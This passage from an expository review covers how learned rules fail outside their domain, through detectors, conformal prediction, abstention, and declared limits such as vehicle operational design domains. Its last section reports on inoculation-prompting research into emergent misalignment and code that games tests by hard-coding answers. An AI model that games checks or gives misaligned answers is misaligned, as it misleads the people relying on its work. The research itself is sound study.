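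It is also unclear whether writing such facts down would be enough, since the agent in the discounting case ignored an explicit instruction in the task itself. Zhang and Lin propose an experiment that would help settle this, but they have not run it. Agents would receive the same corrected skills in three versions. The first would be unchanged, the second would add a general reminder to check the new task's requirements, and the third would state when each rule applies, using only information from the original task. The model and computing budget would stay the same.

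The experiment would include the reminder because any warning might make an agent more careful. If the reminder worked as well as the specific conditions, there would be little reason to write them. As with the car-wash question, general caution could be mistaken for better judgment, so the experiment would also have to count how often agents still followed useful rules, such as opening and closing tickets.

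## Can a system tell when it has left the domain it learned?

In the discounting and court cases, researchers identified the missing condition only after an agent had made a mistake. Software could instead monitor a rule in use for signs that it has left its domain. It can examine each new case, compare a batch of recent cases with the training data, or check the rule's answers against correct ones as these become available.

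An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. One common score is based on the model's confidence in its top answer, with lower confidence indicating a less familiar input. Another measures how far the input's features (the values a network computes just before its final layer) are from the average features of the nearest training class, relative to the usual spread. For example, if a feature averages 10 in that class with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away.

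A batch test checks whether a group of recent inputs could plausibly have come from the training distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, such as age. It compares the share of cases at or below each value in each group and takes the largest gap. If 50% of the training patients but only 40% of this month's patients are 60 or younger, the largest gap is at least 10 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, a gap above about 6 points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100,000 in each, that threshold drops to about 0.6 points, so a large test can flag differences too small to matter.

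Tracking a model's errors requires labels, so someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, compare it with the model's answer, and repeat this over time.

| | Inputs shift | Answers become more or less common | Relation between inputs and answers shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring single inputs | Only if the new inputs look unlike the training cases | Rarely | No |
| Batch test | Yes, with enough cases | Usually | No |
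| Error tracking | If accuracy changes | If accuracy changes, and labels also show the new rate | If accuracy changes |

The middle column follows from the earlier example of two hospitals that differed only in how many patients were ill. No single record would seem unfamiliar, but a batch test would detect that the share of positive tests had fallen from 26% to about 12%. The batch test could not show whether illness had become rarer or the mix of patients had changed in some other way.

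Most research on out-of-distribution detectors concerns inputs whose correct label was absent from the training data, such as a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) focuses on these cases and on covariate shift because both affect the inputs directly.

### Why a changed relation is invisible without labels

Suppose a hospital's records keep the same distribution but the right answers change. A check without labels can use only the records and the model's outputs, and the outputs depend on nothing but the records. The result of the check therefore has the same distribution before and after the change. A batch test that gives a false alarm in 5% of months will also give an alarm in 5% of months after the change, whether the new answers differ for one patient in a hundred or for all of them. Neither more records nor a better test would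 help. (The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation rest on the same fact.)

The sepsis definitions compared at Mass General Brigham are an example, because switching definitions changed the right answers but not the records. In practice, a new guideline or billing rule may also change what doctors write in the records, in which case a batch test might give an indirect warning.

### How many labels it takes

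A modest number of labels is enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time in its source domain, and a hospital wants to know if its accuracy has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of noticing the fall. The standard approximation for the number of randomly chosen cases is

n = [(1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 1.282 · √(0.8 · 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 101

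where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 90%. A simple version is to label 100 cases and raise an alarm if the model gets 16 or more wrong. This gives a false alarm 4% of the time and detects the fall 87% of the time, so reaching the full 90% takes a few more cases. Smaller changes are much harder to find. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 360 cases.

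The number also grows when the cases that matter are rare. To learn whether a sepsis model now catches 80% of septic patients instead of 90%, a hospital needs about 100 septic patients. If 2% of its patients have sepsis, it has to determine whether about 5,000 patients have it.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that runs it every month on a model whose accuracy hasn't dropped has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Sequential methods avoid this by setting the threshold for the whole series of checks. A cumulative sum chart, which comes from factory quality control, keeps a running total that rises by log(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.69 after each wrong answer, falls by 0.12 after each right one, and never goes below zero. At 90% accuracy the total tends to drift down, and at 80% it tends to drift up until it crosses the alarm line. Raising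 the line reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real drop in accuracy.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Labels cost money and often arrive late, so much research goes into scoring single inputs without them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of these methods cannot work reliably, because a model trained only to tell its own classes apart need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network produced much the same features for dogs as for cats, and a distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

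Confidence scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to novelty. A photograph of several objects gets a low score because several labels are defensible, even when the training data included many such photographs. But pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as ordinary photographs. In tests of 14 image models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

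The usual remedies helped only in part:

- Adding an "anything else" class works if its examples resemble what turns up later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, so the network became worse at the cases it should have handled.
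- Larger models and more training data reduced the errors, but slowly.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already raised a different objection, which applies even to a perfect detector. Users want to avoid wrong answers, and detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't ensure that, because a model may handle unfamiliar inputs well and familiar ones badly. When they brightened photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became unfamiliar. Suppose a system receives equal numbers of original and slightly brightened photographs, and a detector rejects exactly the brightened ones. The detector stops 76% of the errors, but four out of five answers it rejects are correct.

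They then simulated a perfect detector in 54 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar data. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar inputs. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted or altered to cause errors. The 7% probably understates the problem, because it depends on the share of new objects in the test. If a network is wrong about 6.3% of familiar inputs and only 1% of inputs are new, a perfect detector misses 86% of the errors.

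Guérin and colleagues would judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. This measure is closer to what a user wants, but it requires labels, and a monitor that catches errors well in the source domain may not do so in the target domain.

### Replies to the criticism

Some of the bad results come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the "unfamiliar" part of one widely used test contained a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. The paper still accepts the broader argument of Li, Lu and colleagues, and notes that their benchmarks did not have this flaw.

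A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), offers an alternative definition of the detector's task: to flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". By that standard, a blurred photograph of a cat should pass if the model still recognises the cat. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors of the time did badly on such images because they relied too heavily on changes in appearance.

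Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two scores instead of one, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if the input seems familiar enough and the model seems likely enough to be right. This brought clear gains when the new images were very different from the training set but only marginal ones when they were similar, where Li, Lu and colleagues would expect trouble. One of the study's two measures uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the test data. Two thresholds can never do worse than one by that measure, since a user could always set one to accept every input. A hospital would have to choose its thresholds without knowing which future cases were unfamiliar.

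Safety engineers tend to treat detectors as one safeguard among several. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

1. Before the network runs, a rule checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the conditions the system is meant for, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
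2. A second monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects it if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. After the network runs, a third monitor checks whether its internal values fall within the ranges they had during correct detections in training.

Each catches problems the others can miss. Fog doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position, so a foggy image would pass the first rule. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met that rule's conditions, and the researchers removed the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related check on the network's internal state. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when the features the network normally relies on are absent, and the system should then discard the answer.

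Layers are a sensible response to the criticism, but none of these monitors uses labels, so none would detect a change in the right answer for the same image.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also indicate uncertainty by returning several possible answers. Conformal prediction uses a classifier's probabilities to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, 1 − α, where α is the acceptable share of misses, for instance 0.1.

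1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model found the right answer implausible.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

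With 99 calibration cases and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for asthma and 5% for a blood clot, it returns pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because a poor model produces larger sets. However, the 90% is an average over all patients, and the rate may be lower for a particular group.

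Moving to another hospital breaks exchangeability. If the patients there are harder to diagnose, so that only 80% of right answers score 0.85 or lower, the sets will contain the right answer only 80% of the time. Nothing about the sets will show this, so conformal prediction can fail as silently as an ordinary classifier.

### A limit on what unlabelled data can guarantee

Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proved a limit on any repair. Suppose a method has labelled source cases but only unlabelled target inputs, and must reach a coverage of 1 − α (the share of sets that contain the right answer) whatever the relation between inputs and answers in the target domain. With *K* possible answers, the average size of its sets must in the worst case be at least

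(1 − α) · K

For 90% coverage with 100 possible answers, that is 90 answers per set, which is useless.

The proof uses a target domain where the right answer is random, with all *K* answers equally likely for every input. A set of *m* answers then contains the right one with probability *m* / *K*. Coverage is the average of this probability, so a coverage of 1 − α requires an average set size of at least (1 − α) · *K*.

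This worst case is extreme and doesn't by itself show why labels matter, since even a method with unlimited target labels would need sets that large if the answers were random. Labels matter because they would reveal whether the answers are random. A method without target labels receives the same data whether the answers are random or the old relation still holds. If the target's relation may be entirely unrelated to the source's, the method must return the same huge sets in both cases for the guarantee to hold.

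### Widening the sets as mismatch grows

Any useful method therefore needs an assumption about how the domains are related. Doula considers an organisation that replaces a sensor. The organisation has labelled images from the old sensor, none from the new one, and unlabelled pairs of images that the two sensors took of the same scene.

1. Use the pairs to learn a conversion from old images to new ones, and convert the labelled images.
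2. Run the new sensor's classifier on the converted images and on real new ones, and record its uncertainty (1 minus its highest probability) for each.
3. Compare the two groups with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how much more uncertain the classifier is on real images. Add a margin for sampling error, and call the result δ.
4. Replace α with α − δ, or with zero if δ is larger than α, and run conformal prediction on the converted images.

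If α is 0.10 and δ is 0.04, the method uses 0.06 instead of 0.10. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold moves from the 90th score to the 94th, so the sets grow. With 1,000 unlabelled images in each group and 95% confidence, the margin alone takes up 0.094 of the 0.10 allowance, so the sets become nearly as wide as the method can make them even if the groups match perfectly.

The table gives results for a target coverage of 90%. The rows on distorted photographs average 20 conditions, such as blur and low contrast.

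| | Converted images only | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs, 100 classes | 89% coverage, 37 answers per set | 92%, 44 answers |
| Distorted photographs, 200 classes | 90%, 70 answers | 93%, 86 answers |
| Radar to colour satellite images | 90%, 1.0 answers | 99%, 2.5 answers |

The sets for photographs are large mainly because the classifiers do badly on distorted images. Even calibrating on labelled target images, which avoids the shift, gave 38 answers per set for the 100-class task.

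Without the correction, coverage fell more than one percentage point below target in only 11 of 328 configurations. The correction restored coverage in all 11, but it overshot the target, averaging 98% coverage with sets 1.8 times as large.

The guarantee assumes that correct labels become harder to predict by no more than the classifier's uncertainty indicates, plus a small allowance. Checking this assumption requires labels from the new domain. All of these experiments changed the images but kept their correct labels the same. The correction would not respond if only the correct labels changed.

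### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer or handing the case to someone else. It turns a possible silent failure into a visible one, because the user knows that the system did not answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied abstention under shift. Their system answers a question only if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. They use labelled cases to choose the highest threshold at which they can be 95% confident that at most 10% of the system's answers are wrong.

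With a threshold set on questions from ARC, a school science test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.5% of other ARC questions. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a much harder exam, it answered only 28.8% of them. Users would notice that the system was much less useful, but a strict threshold from a hard exam is unlikely to let through many wrong answers on an easier one.

When the threshold was set on NQ Open and applied to TriviaQA, both sets of open-ended questions, the system answered nothing. Salem and colleagues conclude that thresholds cannot transfer between such tasks. But the system also answered nothing when they set the threshold on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, so the transfer cannot fully explain the result. Perhaps the models were wrong too often, or their uncertainty was too uninformative, for any threshold to meet the 10% limit. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B also answered no ARC questions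 with thresholds from MMLU-Pro. Both get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong, so there was no useful threshold to transfer.

A fairly small number of labels from the target restored most of Llama's answers on ARC.

| Labelled ARC questions used to set the threshold | Share of ARC questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

The first row contains a zero because even a model that makes no mistakes must answer 29 questions before we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 10% (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05).

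Abstention can also fail silently when the threshold is too lenient for the new domain. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt and kept it after switching to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among its answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. The share of questions answered fell from 87% to 67%, which an operator might well have mistaken for extra caution. Setting a new threshold with labelled answers to the new prompt cut the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions.

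The drawback of abstention is easy to overlook because the usual measures count only the answers a system gives, so a system that never answers has no recorded errors. Salem and colleagues also set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, and applied a stricter statistical standard. Qwen's error rate then stayed under 10% in all 500 trials, compared with 89% of trials for a single threshold, but the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 48%. When they made a single threshold strict enough that the model answered equally few questions, it limited errors on hard questions about as well, so most of the added safety had come from answering fewer questions.

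If a hospital's system gives an answer for 48% of patients, staff must assess the other 52% without its help, and these are mostly the harder cases. The system also answers less often for groups on which it makes more mistakes, so staff must assess a larger share of those patients.

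## What should a declared limit say, and how can it be enforced?

A hospital that installs a sepsis score or an office that reuses an agent's notes needs to know, before the rule fails, when it applies. Abstention thresholds and novelty detectors infer this from data, while a declared limit states it in advance, in terms that someone can check. Several professions already write such limits, with different requirements for what the author must state and who must check it.

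### Who has to check

A precondition is a strict form of declared limit used in programming. It is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs. A routine that computes square roots might require that its input is not negative. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, made preconditions part of a general method for writing reliable software. Each routine also has a postcondition, which states what will be true when it finishes. The calling code must satisfy the precondition, and in return the routine must satisfy the postcondition. *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions*, the documentation for Meyer's programming language Eiffel, compares this to a telephone contract. The customer has to pay the bill, and the company owes no service to a customer who hasn't paid.

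The contract makes one side responsible for each condition. Without it, the caller may assume that the routine checks its inputs, while the routine's author assumes that the caller has already checked them.

Eiffel cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, as a warning. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, stored a value related to horizontal speed in a format that could not hold numbers above 32,767. Engineers had calculated that Ariane 4 would never exceed this limit, so they left out protection against larger values. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the number did not fit, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. The code depended on the limit, but nobody had written it where the people reusing the code would find it. Writing it down would have helped only if someone had then compared it with Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

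A precondition has to be exact enough for a computer to check. A computer can check "the input is not negative", but it can't check "the patient resembles those in the study" until someone defines resemblance. Meyer discusses the limits of formal languages for writing contracts in an interview with Venners in *Design by Contract*.

### Measuring distance from the evidence

Toxicologists have tried to define resemblance. They use models that predict how toxic a chemical is from descriptors, which are numbers such as its molecular weight or solubility in fat. Since 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has held that a model for regulatory use should have a defined domain of applicability, the range of chemicals and responses for which its predictions are reliable. The model should also have a defined outcome, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of its accuracy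 and, if possible, a mechanistic explanation.

A valid model can still give an invalid result for a particular chemical. OECD (2023) therefore added four principles for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the model's domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the purpose. The second edition of OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

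For linear models, a common test of whether a chemical lies within the domain is its leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

*X* is a table with one row for each of the *n* training compounds. Each row contains a 1 followed by the compound's *p* descriptors, and *x* is the same list for the new compound. The usual warning level is

3(p + 1) / n

With 60 compounds and 4 descriptors, the warning level is 3 × 5 / 60 = 0.25. That is three times the average leverage of the training compounds, which is 5 / 60 = 0.083 because their leverages always add up to p + 1.

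If the descriptors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to

h = (1 + z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄²) / 60

where each *z* is the number of standard deviations between the new compound's descriptor and the training average. A compound one standard deviation from the average on all four has a leverage of 5 / 60 = 0.083 and passes. At two standard deviations on all four, the leverage is 17 / 60 = 0.28, which triggers the warning. When descriptors are correlated, the full formula also flags unusual combinations of ordinary values, which a separate check on each descriptor would miss.

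Leverage has three serious blind spots:

- It measures distance from the average, not from the nearest training compound. If the training compounds form two separate clusters, a compound halfway between them can have the lowest possible leverage, 1 / 60, without resembling any of them.
- It uses only the chosen descriptors. Two molecules with the same four values have the same leverage, even if one contains a reactive group that damages DNA.
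- It uses no toxicity data, so it can't respond if the relation between structure and toxicity differs in another species or another laboratory's procedure.

Accuracy also doesn't drop suddenly at 0.25. If the linear relation holds everywhere, the standard error of a prediction is proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the leverage. This factor is 1.04 at the average leverage and 1.12 at the warning level, an increase of only 7%. The main danger is that the relation may not be linear outside the training data, and leverage can't show whether it is.

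Other definitions fill some of these gaps. Dimitrov and colleagues proposed a four-stage check of a chemical's general properties, its structural fragments, its mechanism of toxicity and how the body transforms it. But with so many methods in use, "inside the domain" can mean different things for different models. Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) complain in *Applicability domain* that this confuses users and makes domains almost impossible to compare. They propose judging separately whether the model applies, whether a particular prediction is reliable, and whether the result is clear enough for a decision.

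### Describing the conditions of use

Vehicle engineers describe the conditions in which a system is meant to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls these the operational design domain (ODD). They include place, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. One example is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only when all three of its conditions are met, which are that it is within a particular military base, in daylight, and travelling at no more than 25 miles per hour.

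The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets out how to write an operational design domain (ODD). It groups operating conditions into fixed scenery, the environment, and moving elements such as traffic. Developers have to define boundaries objectively, so a system that can handle only light rain needs a limit such as 2.5 millimetres per hour. Conditions can depend on each other, such as a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, and can include durations, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

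ISO distinguishes a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) from its target operational domain, the real environment where it will be used, and its current operational domain, the conditions around it now. A city can compare the ODD with the target domain before it admits a vehicle, and the vehicle can compare the ODD with current conditions as it drives.

A declared ODD is not in itself evidence that a vehicle works inside it. The manufacturer sets the limits, and SAE International notes that they may reflect revenue potential or risk management as well as technical ability.

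Machine-learning developers more often use model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format. A card states the model's intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, training and test data, and results for relevant groups of people. The paper's example card, for a smile detector, rules out using the detector to identify emotions because the people who labelled the photographs judged only physical appearance. The card also reports that the detector was more often wrong when it labelled older men as smiling. Readers can use such results to set limits that the developer didn't foresee, but the format doesn't require them to.

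| Form | What the author must state | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | A condition that is either true or false, paired with a promised result | Why the condition is the right one |
| Applicability domain | The chemicals for which predictions are reliable | Which test of membership to use |
| Operational design domain | Measurable limits on surroundings and operation | How the vehicle will detect each condition |
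| Model card | Intended and out-of-scope uses, with test results | Whether a particular case is in scope |

None of these forms includes an expiry date as standard. ASAM, an association that sets automotive software standards, even says in its OpenODD concept paper that an ODD should remain valid for the vehicle's whole lifetime. That may suit a limit on road width, but a hospital's mix of patients can change within months.

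### Four degrees of enforcement

A limit can be enforced to different degrees, and each stronger degree has more requirements.

| Degree | Example | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in prose | A model card | A user who reads it, can tell whether the conditions hold, and has a reason to comply |
| Check that warns | A leverage above 0.25 | A measurable condition, and a person who can respond in time |
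| Check that blocks | A driving system that won't switch on outside its ODD | A verdict on every case before the rule acts, and control over whether it acts |
| Fallback that takes over | A driverless car that parks itself | A second procedure that works outside the limits, and time to switch to it |

SAE International's levels of driving automation include most of this range. At Levels 1 and 2, where the system assists a human driver, the driver decides whether conditions are suitable. A Level 3 system blocks its own use outside the ODD. If it is about to leave the ODD while driving, it asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system has to reach safety without help, for instance by turning on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking. (Level 5 systems have no ODD, because they are meant to drive wherever a person could.)

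Warnings run into the base-rate problem described earlier for medical tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases lie outside a rule's limits, and a check flags 95% of those but also 5% of the cases inside. It gives 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so five warnings in six are false and users may start to ignore them. If the same check blocks the rule, nobody can ignore it, but it stops 495 valid uses to prevent 95 invalid ones. (Evidence on how often people comply comes in a later section.)

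Blocking also requires a limit that software can evaluate. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0 of OpenODD, which lets developers write an ODD in several machine-readable formats. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automatically translates readable descriptions into logical formulas, which a program can use to check whether the current conditions lie within the ODD. However, the check depends on accurate sensor readings. If a rain sensor is stuck at zero, a formula that excludes heavy rain will still be satisfied in a storm.

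The fallback is the most demanding part of a declared limit because it has to work where the original rule does not. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and the ability to do one doesn't imply the ability to do the other. On Ariane 5, the backup guidance computer failed because it ran the same software as the main one. The main computer detected that a number didn't fit in the space allotted to it and shut down, as designed, but the backup had already shut down for the same reason.

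### One rule written as a declared limit

Consider again the doctor who learned at one hospital that an alarm from a certain test usually means illness. The test flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The doctor has formed the habit of treating patients right after an alarm, without waiting for a slower confirmatory test. Suppose the hospital considers this justified if more than half of alarms are right. When a share *s* of patients are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

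0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s))

which exceeds one half when *s* is above 10%. But the 10% false-alarm rate comes from 800 healthy patients, and the true rate could easily be 12%. The break-even point would then be just under 12%, so a cautious author would set the limit there.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | After an alarm, start treatment without waiting for the confirmatory test |
| Trigger | An alarm from the current version of the test, for an adult inpatient on a ward where at least 12% of patients have the illness |
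| Excluded cases | Children, outpatients, and anyone on a ward where the share of ill patients is unknown |
| Evidence | 1,000 adult inpatients at the first hospital, January to June 2026: 200 were ill, and 180 of 260 alarms were right |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the test or the definition of the illness changes |
| Fallback | Order the confirmatory test, and have a doctor examine the patient before any treatment |

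This declaration adds the evidence, the expiry date and the fallback to the three-part audit that Zhou and colleagues proposed for agents' rules. Stating the evidence also shows that the doctor saw the rule work where 20% of patients were ill, but that its use at 12% relies on a calculation, which assumes the test detects illness equally well on other wards.

In March 2027, the doctor gets an alarm for an adult inpatient on each of three wards.

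| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 15% | 2% | Unknown |
| Within the declared limit? | Yes | No | Treated as no |
| Action | Treat now | Fallback | Fallback |
| Expected share of alarms that are right | 61% | 16% | Unknown |

On ward B, where illness is as rare as at the second hospital in the earlier example, the limit stops the doctor from treating everyone who has an alarm.

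Ward C has just opened, so nobody has counted its ill patients. ASAM requires an ODD language to turn every uncertain situation into either "inside" or "outside", and the cautious choice is "outside". A program can easily get this wrong by blocking the rule only when it finds a recorded share below 12%. It would then allow the rule in ward C, which has no recorded share. The program should instead require a recorded share of at least 12% before it allows the rule.

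Here the fallback also helps fill in the missing fact, because each confirmatory test shows whether an alarm was right. If 35 of the first 50 alarms on ward C are right, the hospital can be confident that most alarms there are correct and can revise the declaration.

### The conditions nobody listed

The main objection to declared limits is that people can list only the conditions they have thought of, and the dangerous ones may be among those they missed. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* warns that if an operational design domain (ODD) omits an important condition, the safety assessment may omit it too, which could lead to unanticipated hazards. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet.

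Suppose ward D, a surgical ward, also has 15% ill patients, but recent surgery makes the test flag 40% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Nobody knew that surgery affected the test, so the declaration doesn't mention it and ward D passes every check. Among 1,000 patients, the test gives 135 correct alarms and 340 false ones, so only 28% of alarms are right. The doctor gets no more warning than without a declaration, and may trust the alarms more because the ward passed the checks.

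A declared limit can exclude conditions by default. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions of an operational design domain (ODD), which include everything they don't explicitly exclude, from restrictive ones, which include only what they list. ASAM recommends restrictive definitions as the general default. The argument, quoted from an earlier project, is that a condition missing from the list is then clearly outside the ODD, since nobody can have designed the system for a feature they did not foresee.

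An author can exclude an unknown condition by naming the setting where the evidence came from. If all 1,000 patients were on general medical wards at the first hospital, the author can state this and limit the declaration to those wards. This excludes Ward D, even though the author doesn't know that surgery matters.

But some unlisted conditions still get through:

- A condition can change within the named setting. If the medical wards introduce a drug that causes false alarms, the ward's name stays the same. An expiry date limits how long such an error can last, and tracking the share of confirmed alarms could reveal it sooner.
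- A listed category brings its unlisted varieties with it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) excludes whatever the author doesn't mention, but once the author mentions something, all its unmentioned subtypes are included. Listing "tractors" therefore admits tractors of every colour and power.
- Software can't check for a condition it has no way to represent. Such a condition may be outside the ODD on paper, but if every listed condition holds, the program will report that the vehicle is inside.

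A declaration that lists settings separately for each condition also allows combinations that nobody has tried. Ten conditions with three settings each can combine in 59,049 ways, and no developer will test them all.

### What a restrictive list costs

Restricting the rule to the first hospital's medical wards also excludes ward A, where the rule works. For every 1,000 patients on ward A, the restriction would make 135 ill patients wait for the confirmatory test but spare 85 healthy patients unnecessary treatment. On ward D, it would spare 340 healthy patients but delay treatment for another 135 ill ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does compared with unnecessary treatment. For a fast-moving illness such as sepsis, the restriction could do more harm than the error it prevents.

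Each added condition can reduce the share of cases a rule covers. If each condition holds in 95% of cases, independently of the others, a rule with ten conditions applies to 60% of cases and a rule with twenty applies to 36%. Even a few conditions can substantially limit a rule's use, as with the discarded first-hour scores from Epic's sepsis model and the rejected images in the runway study.

If a system lacks a single ability, that can rule out its use in a whole place. In an example from ASAM, an automated vehicle can handle light and medium traffic in sun or rain, but not cyclists, fog, snow or dense traffic. The city where it is supposed to drive has all four, so the vehicle may not drive itself there at all, although it could presumably manage many trips on quiet, dry days. A conditional limit could allow some of those trips, but only if the vehicle could reliably detect when a cyclist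 or fog was about to appear and could stop safely.

Developers can also widen a limit as evidence comes in. Suppose using a rule saves 10 minutes per case compared with the fallback, and each error loses 10 hours. The rule is then worth using in a new setting if it is wrong in fewer than one case in 60. To be 95% confident of that, a developer would need about 180 test cases without an error, and as many again for each new setting that might behave differently.

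Some fallbacks produce this evidence as they run, as the confirmatory test does on ward C, but others don't. If a car parks itself whenever snow begins, its developer never learns how it would have driven in the snow, so someone has to run separate tests or leave the limit where it is.

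## Can a condition of use be trained into a model?

Many conditions on a language model's behaviour are hard to write as rules that a program can check and enforce. A developer can instead try to train the condition into the model, so that it behaves in a certain way only in a certain context. In inoculation prompting, for example, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples that include an instruction openly requesting an unwanted trait. People later use the model without that instruction, and ideally it then doesn't show the trait.

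Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the method and published it in the same month, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. It is meant for training data in which the same answers teach both something useful and something unwanted, so deleting the bad examples would also delete the good ones.

### Spanish without the capitals

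In a toy experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on solutions to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained one version with an instruction to answer in Spanish in every example, another with an instruction to use capitals, and a third with neither. The table shows how often each version produced only one of the two traits when told only to answer concisely.

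| Trait requested during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

The first version scores near zero in both columns because it learned both traits and usually showed them together. The other two mostly learned only the trait that the instruction left out, although no training example showed that trait alone. The traits separated less cleanly under another neutral prompt, where the version trained with the Spanish instruction wrote English in capitals just 35% of the time.

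### Misaligned answers and hacked tests

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction in every example that described the assistant as ill-intentioned. When tested without the instruction, the model very rarely gave misaligned answers, though it still wrote insecure code. The best wordings brought the rate close to zero, while a near-synonym worked clearly less well. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for three smaller models, whose rates fell from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

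Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming problems whose solutions all cheat. One problem is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor. The training solution always returns 2, which passes the included test with the number 10. The researchers trained the model with four prompts that requested or demonstrated this kind of cheating. With two of them, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because the examples still taught it to follow the task format and write valid code. All four prompts worked better than training normally and asking for a general solution at test time.

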